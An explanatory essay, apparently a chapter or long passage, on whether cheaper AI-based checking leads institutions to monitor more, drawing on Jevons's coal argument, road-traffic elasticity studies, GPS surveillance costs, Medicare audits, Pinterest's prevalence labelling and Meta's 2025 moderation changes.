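# Does cheap AI monitoring lead institutions to oversee more?

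## What it means to oversee more, and what AI changes about the cost

Monitoring means regularly observing or checking conduct, records or outputs against some standard. Banks monitor payments, tax offices monitor returns, and social media companies monitor posts. Checking takes people's time, so institutions often check only part of what they could. Artificial intelligence (AI) is making many of these checks cheaper, but it is not obvious how institutions will respond. The question also applies to the supervision of AI itself. Researchers in that field are looking for "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided.

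Suppose a company's clerks check ten per cent of its transactions for errors and fraud, and a vendor offers software that can read all of them. The company could use the software to check the same ten per cent with fewer clerks, or to check every transaction. It could also keep its sample but apply twenty rules instead of three, check daily instead of quarterly, or start checking staff expense claims. Or it could do nothing until a regulator asks. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, uses the jump from ten per cent to all transactions to illustrate the hypothesis that if checking becomes cheap enough, an organisation with enough unmet demand for it will do much more of it. Hill has no data on whether this happens and presents it as something to test.

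Under the standards of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, auditors can already use software to test every transaction in a set, or to pick out the ones that warrant further investigation.

### Four measures of scope

The scope of monitoring is what an institution oversees, and it has four measures. Coverage is the share of all cases that get any check, ten per cent in the example. A platform can double its checks and still lose coverage if the number of posts triples. Frequency is how often the institution checks. The number of criteria is how many rules it applies to each case. The range of targets and purposes is whom or what it checks and what it does with the results.

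Oversight can grow a great deal by one measure, such as frequency, without growing by another, such as scope. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. These studies ran monthly or quarterly when people labelled the samples, and they run daily now that a language model does. Coverage is still tiny because a typical daily sample for one policy is 10,000 to 100,000 items, from a population that can reach tens of millions. The labels are used only to calculate this statistic, not to act against any post or user. If Pinterest began removing posts based on those labels, the scope of its oversight would widen even if the software processed no more items.

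The lower cost probably caused at least part of the extra checking here. The engineers write that delays had made daily measurement impossible before, which suggests that cost and speed had held it back. But they are describing a system they built, and they compare it with Pinterest's own past, not with a similar platform that lacked the system. They also mention that platforms are increasingly expected to do this kind of measurement under European transparency rules.

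### Scope is not effort

Effort is the human hours and money an institution puts into oversight. It is easy to confuse with scope, but one can rise while the other falls.

Suppose the company has a million transactions a year, and clerks check a sample of 100,000 at five minutes each, which takes about 8,300 hours. If software reads all million and flags 1 per cent, and a clerk needs twenty minutes per flag to find the paperwork and check it, the clerks work about 3,300 hours. Coverage has gone up tenfold and human effort has fallen by 60 per cent. If the software flags 5 per cent instead, the clerks need about 16,700 hours, twice what they started with. The break-even point is a flag rate of 2.5 per cent. Hill deduces, without numbers or observed results, that a small share of a much larger total can still be more work.

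Spending on oversight can also rise while human hours fall. Dobi and colleagues report that AI labelling has roughly 100 times the throughput of human review and costs about 95 per cent less per label. If Pinterest used all of that capacity, it would spend about five times as much on labelling as before, even though people would do far less of it.

In Medicare Advantage, the part of the US public health insurance programme that private insurers run, scope and effort were meant to rise together. The government pays these insurers more for sicker patients, and it audits them to check whether medical records support the diagnoses they submit. In May 2025, CMS, the agency in charge, announced that it would go from auditing about 60 plans a year to auditing all of them, about 550, and from checking 35 records per plan to between 35 and 200 (CMS, 2025). These figures imply an increase from about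 2,100 records a year to between 19,000 and 110,000. The agency also planned to go from 40 medical coders to about 2,000, who would verify flagged diagnoses by hand. Some of the new coders were for a backlog going back to payment year 2018.

The announcement credited technology with making the larger volume possible. Eight months later, Ferraina (2026), in *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, told insurers that the agency was still planning to buy an AI tool to support its coders, and that certified human coders would make every decision that could lead to an overpayment finding. The agency had made checking cheaper without AI by cutting the number of records an insurer may submit for each audited diagnosis from five to two. CMS (2026) then opened audits for two more payment years, in March and May. The second round covered 492 contracts, according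 to a trade newsletter, The HCC Operator's *The cap learns your RAF. The audits learn your book* (2026). The hope of cheaper review may have made the plan easier to announce. But the agency committed to wider audits before it had the tool, so announcing the two together does not show that one caused the other.

### Three kinds of automated checker

"AI makes checking cheaper" covers several technologies, and they lower different costs.

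The oldest form of automated monitoring is the rule-based filter. A person writes a list or a condition, and the software compares every case with it. A company might flag any payment above $10,000 to a supplier it has known for less than a month. A platform might search posts for banned words, or compare a short fingerprint (a "hash") of each uploaded file with those of prohibited files. Running such a filter costs almost nothing per case, so checking every case is cheap. But small alterations defeat it, as Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt*. The company's filter, for example, would miss a payment of $9,999.

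To train a classifier, people first label thousands of cases as acceptable or not. A program then adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those labels, after which it can score new cases. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier is not given the written policy and has to infer it from the examples. This method handles variation that no list could anticipate, and it runs quickly and costs very little per additional case. Adding a rule or otherwise changing the policy is expensive, because someone must collect new labels and retrain the program. Palla and colleagues add that labellers disagree with one another, and that relabelling old examples after a revision is often impractical.

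With a language model, the institution puts the written policy and the case into the same prompt, and the model returns a decision, often with reasons. To change the rule, someone edits the text. This removes most of the labelling work that made each new criterion expensive, and it lets an institution try out a policy for which it has few examples or none. However, each case uses more computation. In October 2025 OpenAI warned that its own model of this kind was hard to scale to everything on a platform, and reported that safety reasoning had taken up to 16 per cent of total compute in some of its recent launches. It therefore used small classifiers to select content for the larger model to assess. It also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples could still be more accurate than the larger model.

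Vendors have since tried to lower the running cost. Jev, a model TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, returns a typed decision with a probability instead of prose. Hill, who takes Jev as a starting point, notes that TypeSafe AI chose the comparisons behind the large savings it reports.

Filters and classifiers mostly make it cheaper to increase coverage and frequency, while language models mostly make it cheaper to add new criteria and targets. An institution that already runs a good classifier over every case cannot gain coverage from a language model. If it expands its oversight, it would probably do so by adding rules.

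### The price of a reading and the price of a usable check

A check is usable when somebody has verified its result and the institution can act on it. With human review and correction included, a usable check can cost many times as much as having a machine read the case once.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with a team of professional reviewers on 1,500 videos at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. The models cost between $25 and $459, and the people cost $974. The models scored 0.86 to 0.91 on F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of violations found), while the people scored 0.98. One of the two best models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost $56, or 94 per cent less than the people. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 960 videos, some 150 of them wrongly.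 Having people review each of those flags at the same rate per video would add about $620 and reduce the saving to around 30 per cent.

This estimate is rough. More than half of Zefr's videos were violations, so reviewers would have an unusually large number of flags to check. The models are now old, and the human score relies on a senior colleague's verification of a sample. Newer models would change the figures, but someone would still have to pay for any remaining review.

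Some of the cost of AI monitoring comes from preparing records and criteria before the machine reads anything. A payment record does not show whether the goods arrived, so the company also needs the invoice and the delivery note in a form that software can use. The criteria need testing because small changes to them can affect the results. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which switching from paragraphs to bullet points changed a model's performance, and *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor rewording of a policy can change decisions about the same content. Editing a rule takes a minute, but checking that it does what its writer meant takes a set of cases that people have already judged. Pinterest does this kind of checking continually. Experts review the prompts, the company tests each new metric against the majority vote of three human labels, and people re-check a random part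 of the daily sample.

Handling exceptions also costs money. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system in which software settles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to people with a written explanation. How many cases count as hard is partly an economic choice. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) compares the cost of a human review with the cost of an uncaught error. If a review always fixes the error, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds the cost of the review divided by the cost of the error. The paper's experiments set this ratio at about 0.64, so a person reviews a case only when the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a missed fraud costs the company $500 and a review costs $5, the threshold falls to one per cent. The price of the machine's reading is not part of this calculation, so a cheaper model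 does not by itself shorten the queue for human review.

Errors matter most when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which one item in a thousand breaks the policy and the software wrongly flags one acceptable item in a thousand. Among a million items, there would be 1,000 violations and 999 false positives (acceptable items flagged as violations), so about half of the flags would be wrong. A platform that acts on its flags must also respond to the people it has wronged. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation needs appeals, deliberation and an understanding of what a community values, and that putting a policy in a prompt provides none of these.

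### Four views of what institutions do

There are four main views of what happens when checking gets cheaper. For the company with its ten per cent sample, they come to this:

- Institutions expand. The company reads every transaction and adds new rules, and the extra checking uses up some or all of the expected saving, which economists call a rebound effect.
- Institutions keep the savings. The company goes on checking ten per cent and spends less on it.
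- Law and politics set the scope. The company checks what its regulator, its board or the latest scandal requires, and the price of software matters little.
- Coverage widens and oversight does not. The software reads everything, but people can properly examine only about as many cases as before.

More than one of these can be true of the same institution. A bank might read every payment because the law requires it, cut its staff, and leave most of the alerts unread.

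All four claims are about what institutions do, which is a separate question from whether wider monitoring is good. Reading every transaction might catch a fraud that the sample would have missed for years. It would also put every honest employee's spending under permanent inspection, and some of them would have to explain purchases that were wrongly flagged. People who disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile can still agree about whether cheap software will lead to wider monitoring.

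## The view that cheaper checking leads to more checking

The argument for expansion is that cheaper checks make it worthwhile for an institution to do checks it had chosen to skip. If a missed fraud costs a company $500 and a check costs $5, checking a group of payments is worthwhile only if more than one in a hundred is fraudulent. Payments to new suppliers might meet that threshold, but the monthly rent probably would not. If the cost of a check falls to 50 cents, the threshold falls to one in a thousand, and all groups with fraud rates in between become worth checking.

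A company that reasons this way will check at least as much as before, and probably more. How much more depends on how many payments fall between the two thresholds, which cannot be determined from theory alone. Economists have tried to measure the same kind of response in other fields, with coal as the classic case.

### Coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that burning coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think, as many people in Britain did in the 1860s, that the country could cope with a dwindling supply through greater efficiency.

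Jevons argued that when a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, its owner's profits rise. The profits attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and customers buy more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that together they burn more coal than the old ones did. He reported that in Scotland the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, and total consumption then rose tenfold. Those two figures imply that iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

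Some uses of coal barely existed until engines improved. Thomas Savery's early steam engine lost so much heat that it was too expensive to run. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". In less than a hundred years engineers made steam engines ten to fifteen times as efficient, and people used them to drain mines and land, supply towns with water and drive machinery. Jevons expected the same to happen with the steam plough, which in 1865 was still about as expensive as horses. Checking staff expense claims could be a modern equivalent, if a company checks none today because it is not worth the trouble.

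Jevons excluded household fires from this argument. They used about a third of the coal, and he thought that most of what people saved there would stay in the ground for later generations. He also admitted that efficiency might not raise consumption within every industry, but argued that growth in one industry would then stimulate others.

The Scottish figures show that efficiency and consumption rose together, but not that one caused the other. Britain was also building railways and iron ships in those decades, which would have raised demand for iron even if the furnaces had stayed the same. John Maynard Keynes later called the argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated", as *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts. Britain did burn more coal, but new mining techniques averted the shortage, according to Newport, a writer on technology and office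 work.

The idea that survived is the rebound effect, which Missemer (2012) traces to this book. A rebound can be small, but in the extreme case, called the "Jevons paradox", it exceeds the saving and total consumption rises.

### A check at a tenth of the cost

The size of the rebound depends on elasticity, or how strongly the quantity of checking responds to its cost. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a small percentage fall in price raises the quantity by that percentage multiplied by the elasticity. At an elasticity of one, the extra quantity offsets the lower price and spending stays the same. Spending falls if the elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one.

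The definition works only for small changes, so applying it to a large fall in cost means breaking the fall into many small steps that compound. If a check costs one-tenth of what it did and the elasticity is the same at every step, the number of checks is multiplied by ten raised to the power of the elasticity. Total spending is multiplied by one-tenth of that factor.

Suppose the company checks 100,000 of its million transactions at $5 each, and the cost per check falls to 50 cents. The same checks would then cost $50,000 instead of $500,000, so the company expects to save $450,000.

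| Elasticity | Checks | Spending | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 (unchanged) | $50,000 (10%) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 316,000 (3.2 times) | $158,000 (32%) | 24% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 (10 times) | $500,000 (unchanged) | 100% |
| 1.3 | 2,000,000 (20 times) | $1,000,000 (double) | 211% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the company does more than three times as many checks and still cuts its spending by two-thirds. At any elasticity between zero and one, an institution both expands its checking and saves money. Researchers therefore can't treat a smaller budget as evidence against expansion, or a larger number of checks as evidence that the savings have gone. They need to know both the number of checks and what they cost to tell the views apart.

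The table also shows when the company runs out of transactions to check. At an elasticity of one, it checks all one million. At 1.3, it pays for two million checks, twice as many as it has transactions. It could use the extra million to check each transaction a second time, apply more rules to each one, or start checking expense claims. A company that already checked half of its transactions would reach this limit as soon as its checks doubled. Checking more often, applying more rules or checking new things can matter more to the people being checked than a larger sample would.

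A real institution's elasticity of demand for checking is unlikely to be constant. The company would presumably check its riskiest payments first, so each further batch would turn up less fraud and the company would have less reason to add more checks. But checking the last few per cent of payments might be worth more than the fraud it finds, since an employee who knows that some payments always go unchecked can target those. New uses for checking can also raise demand again, as the steam plough was supposed to do for coal.

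The size of the fall in cost matters as much as the elasticity. At Zefr, the video-checking company, human review of the flags would have cut the saving from 94 per cent to around 30. With an elasticity of one, a 30 per cent fall in the cost of a usable check would raise the company's coverage from ten per cent to about fourteen, whereas a forecast based only on the price of the model would have predicted full coverage.

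### Roads

The best-measured example of this kind of response is traffic. Economists call it induced demand, meaning use that occurs only because someone added capacity or lowered the cost. It is hard to measure because governments do not build roads at random. If they widen highways where traffic is already growing, road capacity and traffic will increase together even if the new lanes attract no extra drivers. If they build roads to help declining cities, the effect will look smaller than it is.

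Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied 228 metropolitan areas in the United States in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They compared the length of interstate highway lanes in each area with the distance vehicles travelled on them. Comparing areas with one another, and allowing for population and geography, they found an elasticity of 0.86, so ten per cent more road went with 8.6 per cent more traffic. The elasticity was 1.00 when they looked at how each area changed over a decade.

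Neither comparison fully rules out the possibility that traffic was causing the roads. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for old influences on the road network that had nothing to do with modern driving. They used the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850, the railway lines of 1898, and a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, all of which many modern roads follow. If areas that got more highway because of an old railway also have more traffic, after allowing for population and geography, the highway most likely caused it. This method gave their preferred estimate of 1.03, which means that traffic grew about as fast as the roads did.

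When US cities added roads, most of the resulting increase in traffic was new. Duranton and Turner estimate that trucks account for 19 to 29 per cent of the increase, household driving for 9 to 39 per cent, and people moving to the area for 5 to 21 per cent. Traffic diverted from other roads explains at most 10 per cent. Monitoring can also be either new or moved from elsewhere. If an office starts checking every payment by software and stops its surprise visits to suppliers, some of its new checks have only replaced old ones.

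Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that more buses lead to less driving. If some drivers switch to the bus, others take the road space they leave. Similarly, when software takes over a review team's easy cases, new alerts could fill the time this frees.

The 1.03 figure doesn't belong in the table of checks, though, because it describes how traffic responds to road capacity, while the table describes how checking responds to cost. A new lane makes driving quicker only until it fills up, so a trip may end up taking about as long as it did before. The study is good evidence that drivers can fill a large increase in capacity, and its design is far stronger than anything Jevons had. But drivers decide for themselves whether to make a trip and get the benefit of it, and nobody has shown that a compliance department behaves the same way.

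### Hill's hypothesis about machine evaluation

Hill applies this reasoning to organisations. TypeSafe AI named its model Jev after Jevons and invokes his argument to predict that cheaper machine intelligence will open up new uses. Hill treats this prediction as a prompt for research rather than a finding. Hill's "Jevons hypothesis" is that organisations with a lot of unmet demand for machine evaluation will use more of it in total if the cost and delay of one more evaluation fall far enough and the other costs of using it do not cancel the saving.

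The company's unmet demand is for checks on payments with a fraud rate between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The other costs include preparing records, testing criteria and reviewing flags. The hypothesis should include delay because it can limit checking even when money does not, as it did at Pinterest before Pinterest could label its samples daily.

Hill expects checking to grow in several ways besides higher coverage. An organisation might check drafts and intermediate steps as well as the finished work, ask several models about the same case, or have one model check another's output. These kinds of checking have no natural limit, because a company that already checks every transaction can still add further checks of the results.

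The hypothesis could also fail for several reasons. The organisation may have little it wants to check, or may gain little from extra checks. Reviewing exceptions and connecting the software to existing records may cost far more than running the model. Laws or professional rules may limit automation, and managers may not trust the results. Hill adds that the rebound could be partial, with routine checks becoming plentiful while difficult, high-stakes ones stay scarce.

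These conditions are sensible, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute. If an organisation gets cheap software and does not check more, a defender can say it had too little unmet demand. To rule that defence in or out, somebody would have to measure unmet demand before the cost falls. An audit office's list of cases it wanted to open but could not afford would be a reasonable start.

Hill proposes testing the hypothesis by measuring whether a lower total cost leads to more evaluation, separating the price of running a model from the costs of integration, validation, review and correction. Researchers would record how many cases are evaluated, how many criteria are applied to each, how often checks happen and where in the work they take place. They would also compare workflows before and after universal checking becomes affordable, to see whether people spend less time on review or just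 get more exceptions to deal with. Hill also proposes studying how much independent evidence several models provide, how machine scores affect the people who see them, and who sets the thresholds that determine which cases reach a person. These last three questions reflect Hill's distinction between evaluating a case and judging what to do about it.

A before-and-after comparison would still have the problem that Duranton and Turner had to solve, because organisations that want to check more are probably the first to buy the software. A better test would use a fall in cost that reached only some offices, for reasons unrelated to how much they wanted to check. For example, if a head office rolled out a tool to its branches in alphabetical order, the later branches would show what the earlier ones would have done without it.

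### What buyers of AI have done so far

No one has measured how much AI checking increases as its price falls, but some figures show how much AI people buy as it gets cheaper. Vendors mostly charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* assumes that demand for tokens has an elasticity above one, meaning that demand rises by a larger percentage than the price falls, because lower prices make new applications worthwhile.

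In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the price elasticity of demand for AI models. They used data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many providers. Several providers often sell the same model, so the researchers compared how each provider's sales responded to day-to-day differences in price. The estimated elasticity was just above one.

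Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely across the whole market, even though that result sounds like support for expansion. One reason to agree is that a provider that cuts its price takes some of its new business from another provider of the same model, so its sales rise by more than total use does. But their estimate is preliminary and covers only the short run, so it would leave out a company that needs a year to rebuild its checking system around a cheap model.

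They also found that the best models of 2023 became about a thousand times cheaper, while the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly the same because buyers had moved to better models. If checking became cheaper, an institution could likewise buy a more careful reading of the sample it already has. Its oversight would cover no more than before, and it would save little money.

Other figures on AI use link lower prices with higher use but do not establish that one caused the other. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that cheaper kinds of use often had higher volume, but it did not try to establish a cause. Technology questions were by far the most expensive category and were still heavily used. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents went from 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in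 October, while the price fell relative to quality. The paper tried to isolate the effect of price but could not determine whether it was positive or negative, because the more capable versions also attracted more complex work.

### Cost as a limit on the police

The high cost of some kinds of monitoring used to protect people from being watched. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered government agents' use of a GPS device to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks took a large team and several vehicles, so the police did it only in unusually important investigations.

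*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) builds on the legal scholar Harry Surden's idea that the high cost of an activity can work like an unwritten right against it, which disappears when technology makes the activity cheap. The paper estimates the hourly cost of different methods of tracking, counting an FBI agent's time as $50 an hour, including benefits.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
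|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 |
| Two agents in one car | $105 | $105 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $250 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $275 |
| Radio beeper, with two agents following in a car | $113 | $105 |
| "Stingray" (a device that imitates a phone mast), with two agents in a car | $105 | $105 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 |
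| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 |

The cost of tracking a car falls most when agents no longer have to follow it. A beeper reduces the team from five agents to two, but those two must still follow the car day and night. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to install and an hour to remove, plus a service fee of about $40 a month, so tracking a car for up to a month costs $240. Following the car with five others for 28 days would cost $184,800, about 770 times as much. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani gives the ratio as 28, which matches the figures for a single day. Likewise, AI monitoring software that helps a reviewer on every case saves much less than software that leaves most cases with no reviewer.

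Bankston and Soltani's figures cover collecting locations but leave out the equipment and review time that a usable check also needs. Their conclusion holds even with a fairly generous allowance for review. If an agent spent 40 hours going through a month of GPS records, this would add $2,000, and the five cars would still cost over 80 times as much.

They derive a rule for the courts from these figures. If a new technique cuts the cost of the same surveillance to a tenth or less, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches should apply. The rule fits the Court's earlier decisions. Beepers cut the cost of covert car pursuit by a factor of about 2.5, and the Court allowed the police to use them on public roads in the 1980s. GPS cut the cost by a factor of far more than ten.

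Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. A more serious weakness is that the result depends on which older technology a court uses for comparison. They compare GPS with beepers, the previous generation of technology, and count GPS and phone tracking as one generation. If courts counted every new product as a generation, three successive products that each cut the cost fivefold would make tracking 125 times cheaper without any of them crossing the line.

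The rule sets out when the law should step in, regardless of how much the police actually expanded their tracking. But the essay does contain some evidence about that expansion. At the time of the ruling, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Following 3,000 people covertly would take 15,000 agents at five per target, and in 2013 the FBI had 13,785 special agents. The 15,000 figure assumes that agents work around the clock. If they worked 50 hours a week, it would take about 50,000 of them.

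Most of this tracking could not have happened at the old cost, which makes it unusually good evidence that monitoring expands when it gets cheaper. We still can't calculate an elasticity from it, because Bankston and Soltani do not report how many people the FBI followed before GPS. Suppose it was 100 at a time, with five cars following each. The number of targets would then have risen thirtyfold while the cost of each fell about 770-fold. The elasticity would be about 0.5, and the FBI would be spending about 4 per cent of what it spent before. Its spending would have stayed the same only if it had been following about four people before GPS.

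After the ruling, the FBI had to get warrants for the devices or switch them off. In many cases it replaced GPS with teams of six to eight agents, according to a news report that Bankston and Soltani cite. It was evidently willing to assign a team to some targets. The growth in tracking probably came from the others, whom it would not have followed if each had required a team.

### Budgets are not markets

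Any argument that extends Jevons's reasoning about coal to public agencies such as the FBI has a problem, because the mechanism he described depends on a market. When a furnace owner saves coal, the profits attract competitors, the price of iron falls, and customers buy more. None of these steps happens when a tax office saves money on audits, because the office makes no profit, no rival tax office opens, and taxpayers do not order extra audits when audits become cheaper.

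The coal argument is most convincing where someone sells checks to customers who are free to buy more. Zefr, for example, sells its checks to advertisers, who may well buy more of them at a lower price. Companies also pay audit firms, but a company that needs one audit a year by law will not buy a second because the price falls.

Inside an organisation, the people who ask for checks often do not pay for them. A detective who requests a phone's location does not pay the phone company's fee herself. Once the organisation has bought the software, another search or rule may cost the person who wants it nothing. Newport gives the example of email and the messaging service Slack, which made it so easy to contact a colleague that the average office worker now faces an interruption every two minutes. This is commentary rather than a controlled study, but it shows how use can grow inside organisations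 without a market price. Just as a message saves the sender time but takes up the recipient's, a manager who adds a rule to the company's software may never see the alerts that somebody else has to review.

A fixed budget can also lead an agency to check more. Suppose a legislature gives an inspection office $10 million a year that it may spend only on inspections, and the cost of an inspection falls to a tenth. If the office spends the whole budget, it will do ten times as many inspections, even if nobody wanted more. Its elasticity is exactly one. In practice the change would be slower, because an office with a hundred inspectors under contract cannot quickly shift the money for their salaries to software, though it could assign them to review what the software flags.

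The elasticity can go above one only if somebody gives the office more money because inspections have become cheaper. This is easiest to imagine where checks bring money in, as when Medicare's auditors recover overpayments from insurers. If each dollar of auditing recovers five, the auditors have a good case for a larger budget, and their position is a little like that of the furnace owners. Most inspection offices cannot make that case. If the finance ministry notices that inspections now cost a tenth as much and cuts the budget to $1 million, the office will do as many inspections as it did before.

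## The view that institutions keep the savings

On this view, most institutions will spend less on inspections when inspections become cheaper, as when a finance ministry cuts an inspection budget. They had reasons for checking as much as they did, which cheaper software does not change.

### Fixed mandates

Many institutions check because someone requires them to, and the requirement often specifies an amount. Suppose a bank lends money to the company with a million transactions, on condition that it checks ten per cent of them. If each check becomes ten times cheaper, the company can still meet the condition by checking ten per cent, for a tenth of the original cost and without asking anyone. To check more, somebody at the company would have to propose the extra checks, explain their purpose, and take responsibility for whatever they turn up.

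The extra checks may also find too little to pay for themselves if the company already checks its riskiest payments. Suppose the riskiest 100,000 contain 1,500 frauds, the next 100,000 contain 80, and the other 800,000 contain 200. At $500 per fraud, checking the first group is worth $750,000, which justifies the $500,000 it costs at $5 a check. At 50 cents a check, the second group would cost $50,000 and save only $40,000. The rest would cost $400,000 and save $100,000. The company should leave its sample as it is and keep the $450,000. Its elasticity is zero, even though the price fell by 90 per cent. (This assumes that fraudsters don't move to the payments that nobody checks.)

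The head of compliance might want more checks, but she probably does not control the money. A finance director weighs a definite saving this year against an uncertain number of future frauds that extra checks might catch. Those checks also make work for other departments, since someone has to investigate each fraud and answer each complaint about a false accusation. Unless the compliance office has a powerful ally, the finance director will probably spend the savings on something else.

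This argument is weaker where an institution writes its own mandate, because it can expand the mandate whenever it likes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is in that position for much of what it checks, since it writes its own rules for users, the Community Standards. It also builds its own AI models. If Meta still keeps its savings, that is fairly strong evidence for the view. However, most of the figures come from Meta, which decides what to count and how.

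### Meta searches for less

Meta used to automatically scan Facebook and Instagram for violations of all its policies. In January 2025 it announced that it would focus these scans on illegal and high-severity material, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, and rely more on user reports before acting on less serious violations. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* recounts that Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that scanning for everything had resulted in "too many mistakes". Kaplan also complained of "mission creep" in the rules, and Meta dropped some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender.

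Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it removed millions of items every day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily.

The price of software had little to do with this decision. Meta already had the classifiers, and running them on one more post cost almost nothing. It dropped the checks because acting on the results went wrong so often. This counts against the view that cheap checking expands automatically, but it isn't an example of an institution keeping its savings, because no fall in cost came first. Politics may also have mattered, since Meta announced the change two weeks before Donald Trump, who had long accused it of censorship, returned to the presidency.

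Removals then fell sharply. According to Meta counts cited by EMARKETER, removals of hateful posts fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the same quarter of 2025, and the number of pieces of bullying and harassment Meta acted on fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. The 2025 figure for hateful posts was the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

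In other categories, the trend depends on the starting point. Engadget reports that spam removals halved in one quarter, from 730 million to 366 million, but were only 16 per cent lower than a year earlier. Removals of fake accounts fell from 1.4 billion to 1 billion over the quarter but were up from 631 million a year earlier. Spammers work in waves, so these two categories are a poor measure of how hard Meta was looking.

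Fewer mistakes can explain only part of the fall. If one or two removals in ten were wrong, and Meta had eliminated all those mistakes without changing anything else, removals would have fallen by 10 to 20 per cent, but removals of hateful posts fell by 54 per cent. Unless mistakes were much more common in that category, most of the difference must have come from violations that stayed up, posts the new rules allowed, or people posting less hate.

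Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 per cent. Meta achieved this partly by switching off some automated systems and requiring more confidence before removing content, sometimes with several layers of review.

The share of removals that were wrong seems to have fallen less than the number of mistakes. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80 to 90 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90 per cent for Facebook and more than 87 per cent for Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 and 92 per cent at the end of June 2026. Meta therefore probably made fewer mistakes partly because it removed fewer posts. The comparison is loose because the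 75 per cent covers only the United States, while the precision figures are global. Meta also estimates precision from samples of the content it has acted on (*Precision*, 2025), so violations it misses do not affect the figure.

### Did the abandoned checks matter?

Prevalence, Meta's estimate of how often people see content that breaks its rules, is the most important figure for the savings view. If Meta removes half as many hateful posts and people don't see such posts more often, the checks it dropped were achieving little, like the checks on the company's 900,000 safer transactions.

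Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation in the first quarter of 2025. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent. Violent and graphic content there rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, so people saw roughly 40 per cent more of it. Meta attributed this increase to more people sharing such content and to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes.

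These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because both Meta's rules and its measurement methods have changed. Meta counts only violations of its current rules, so a hateful post that became acceptable in January 2025 can spread without raising prevalence. The prevalence of violent content on Facebook had reached 0.19–0.20 per cent by the autumn of 2025, about twice the level in the spring, and Meta attributed that autumn's increases largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label its samples. In the last quarter of the year the figure fell to 0.15–0.16 per cent, which the company credited to adjustments in its detection technology. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) then announced that AI would help to measure prevalence from the next report onwards. That report again described prevalence as consistent, but a gradual rise would be hard to detect after two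 changes of method.

*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a much worse result from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an outside group that campaigns for stricter moderation. The group found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Both this finding and Meta's could be true, because the group may count comments that Meta's rules now permit. In that case, Meta narrowed both its rules and its searches, and its own figures would cover only what still fell within them.

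### Language models take over reviews

In May 2025, Meta said it was using language models to take some harmless posts out of the review queue so that reviewers could spend their time on posts more likely to break its rules. By December, the company was planning for "less human review" in areas that it could easily automate.

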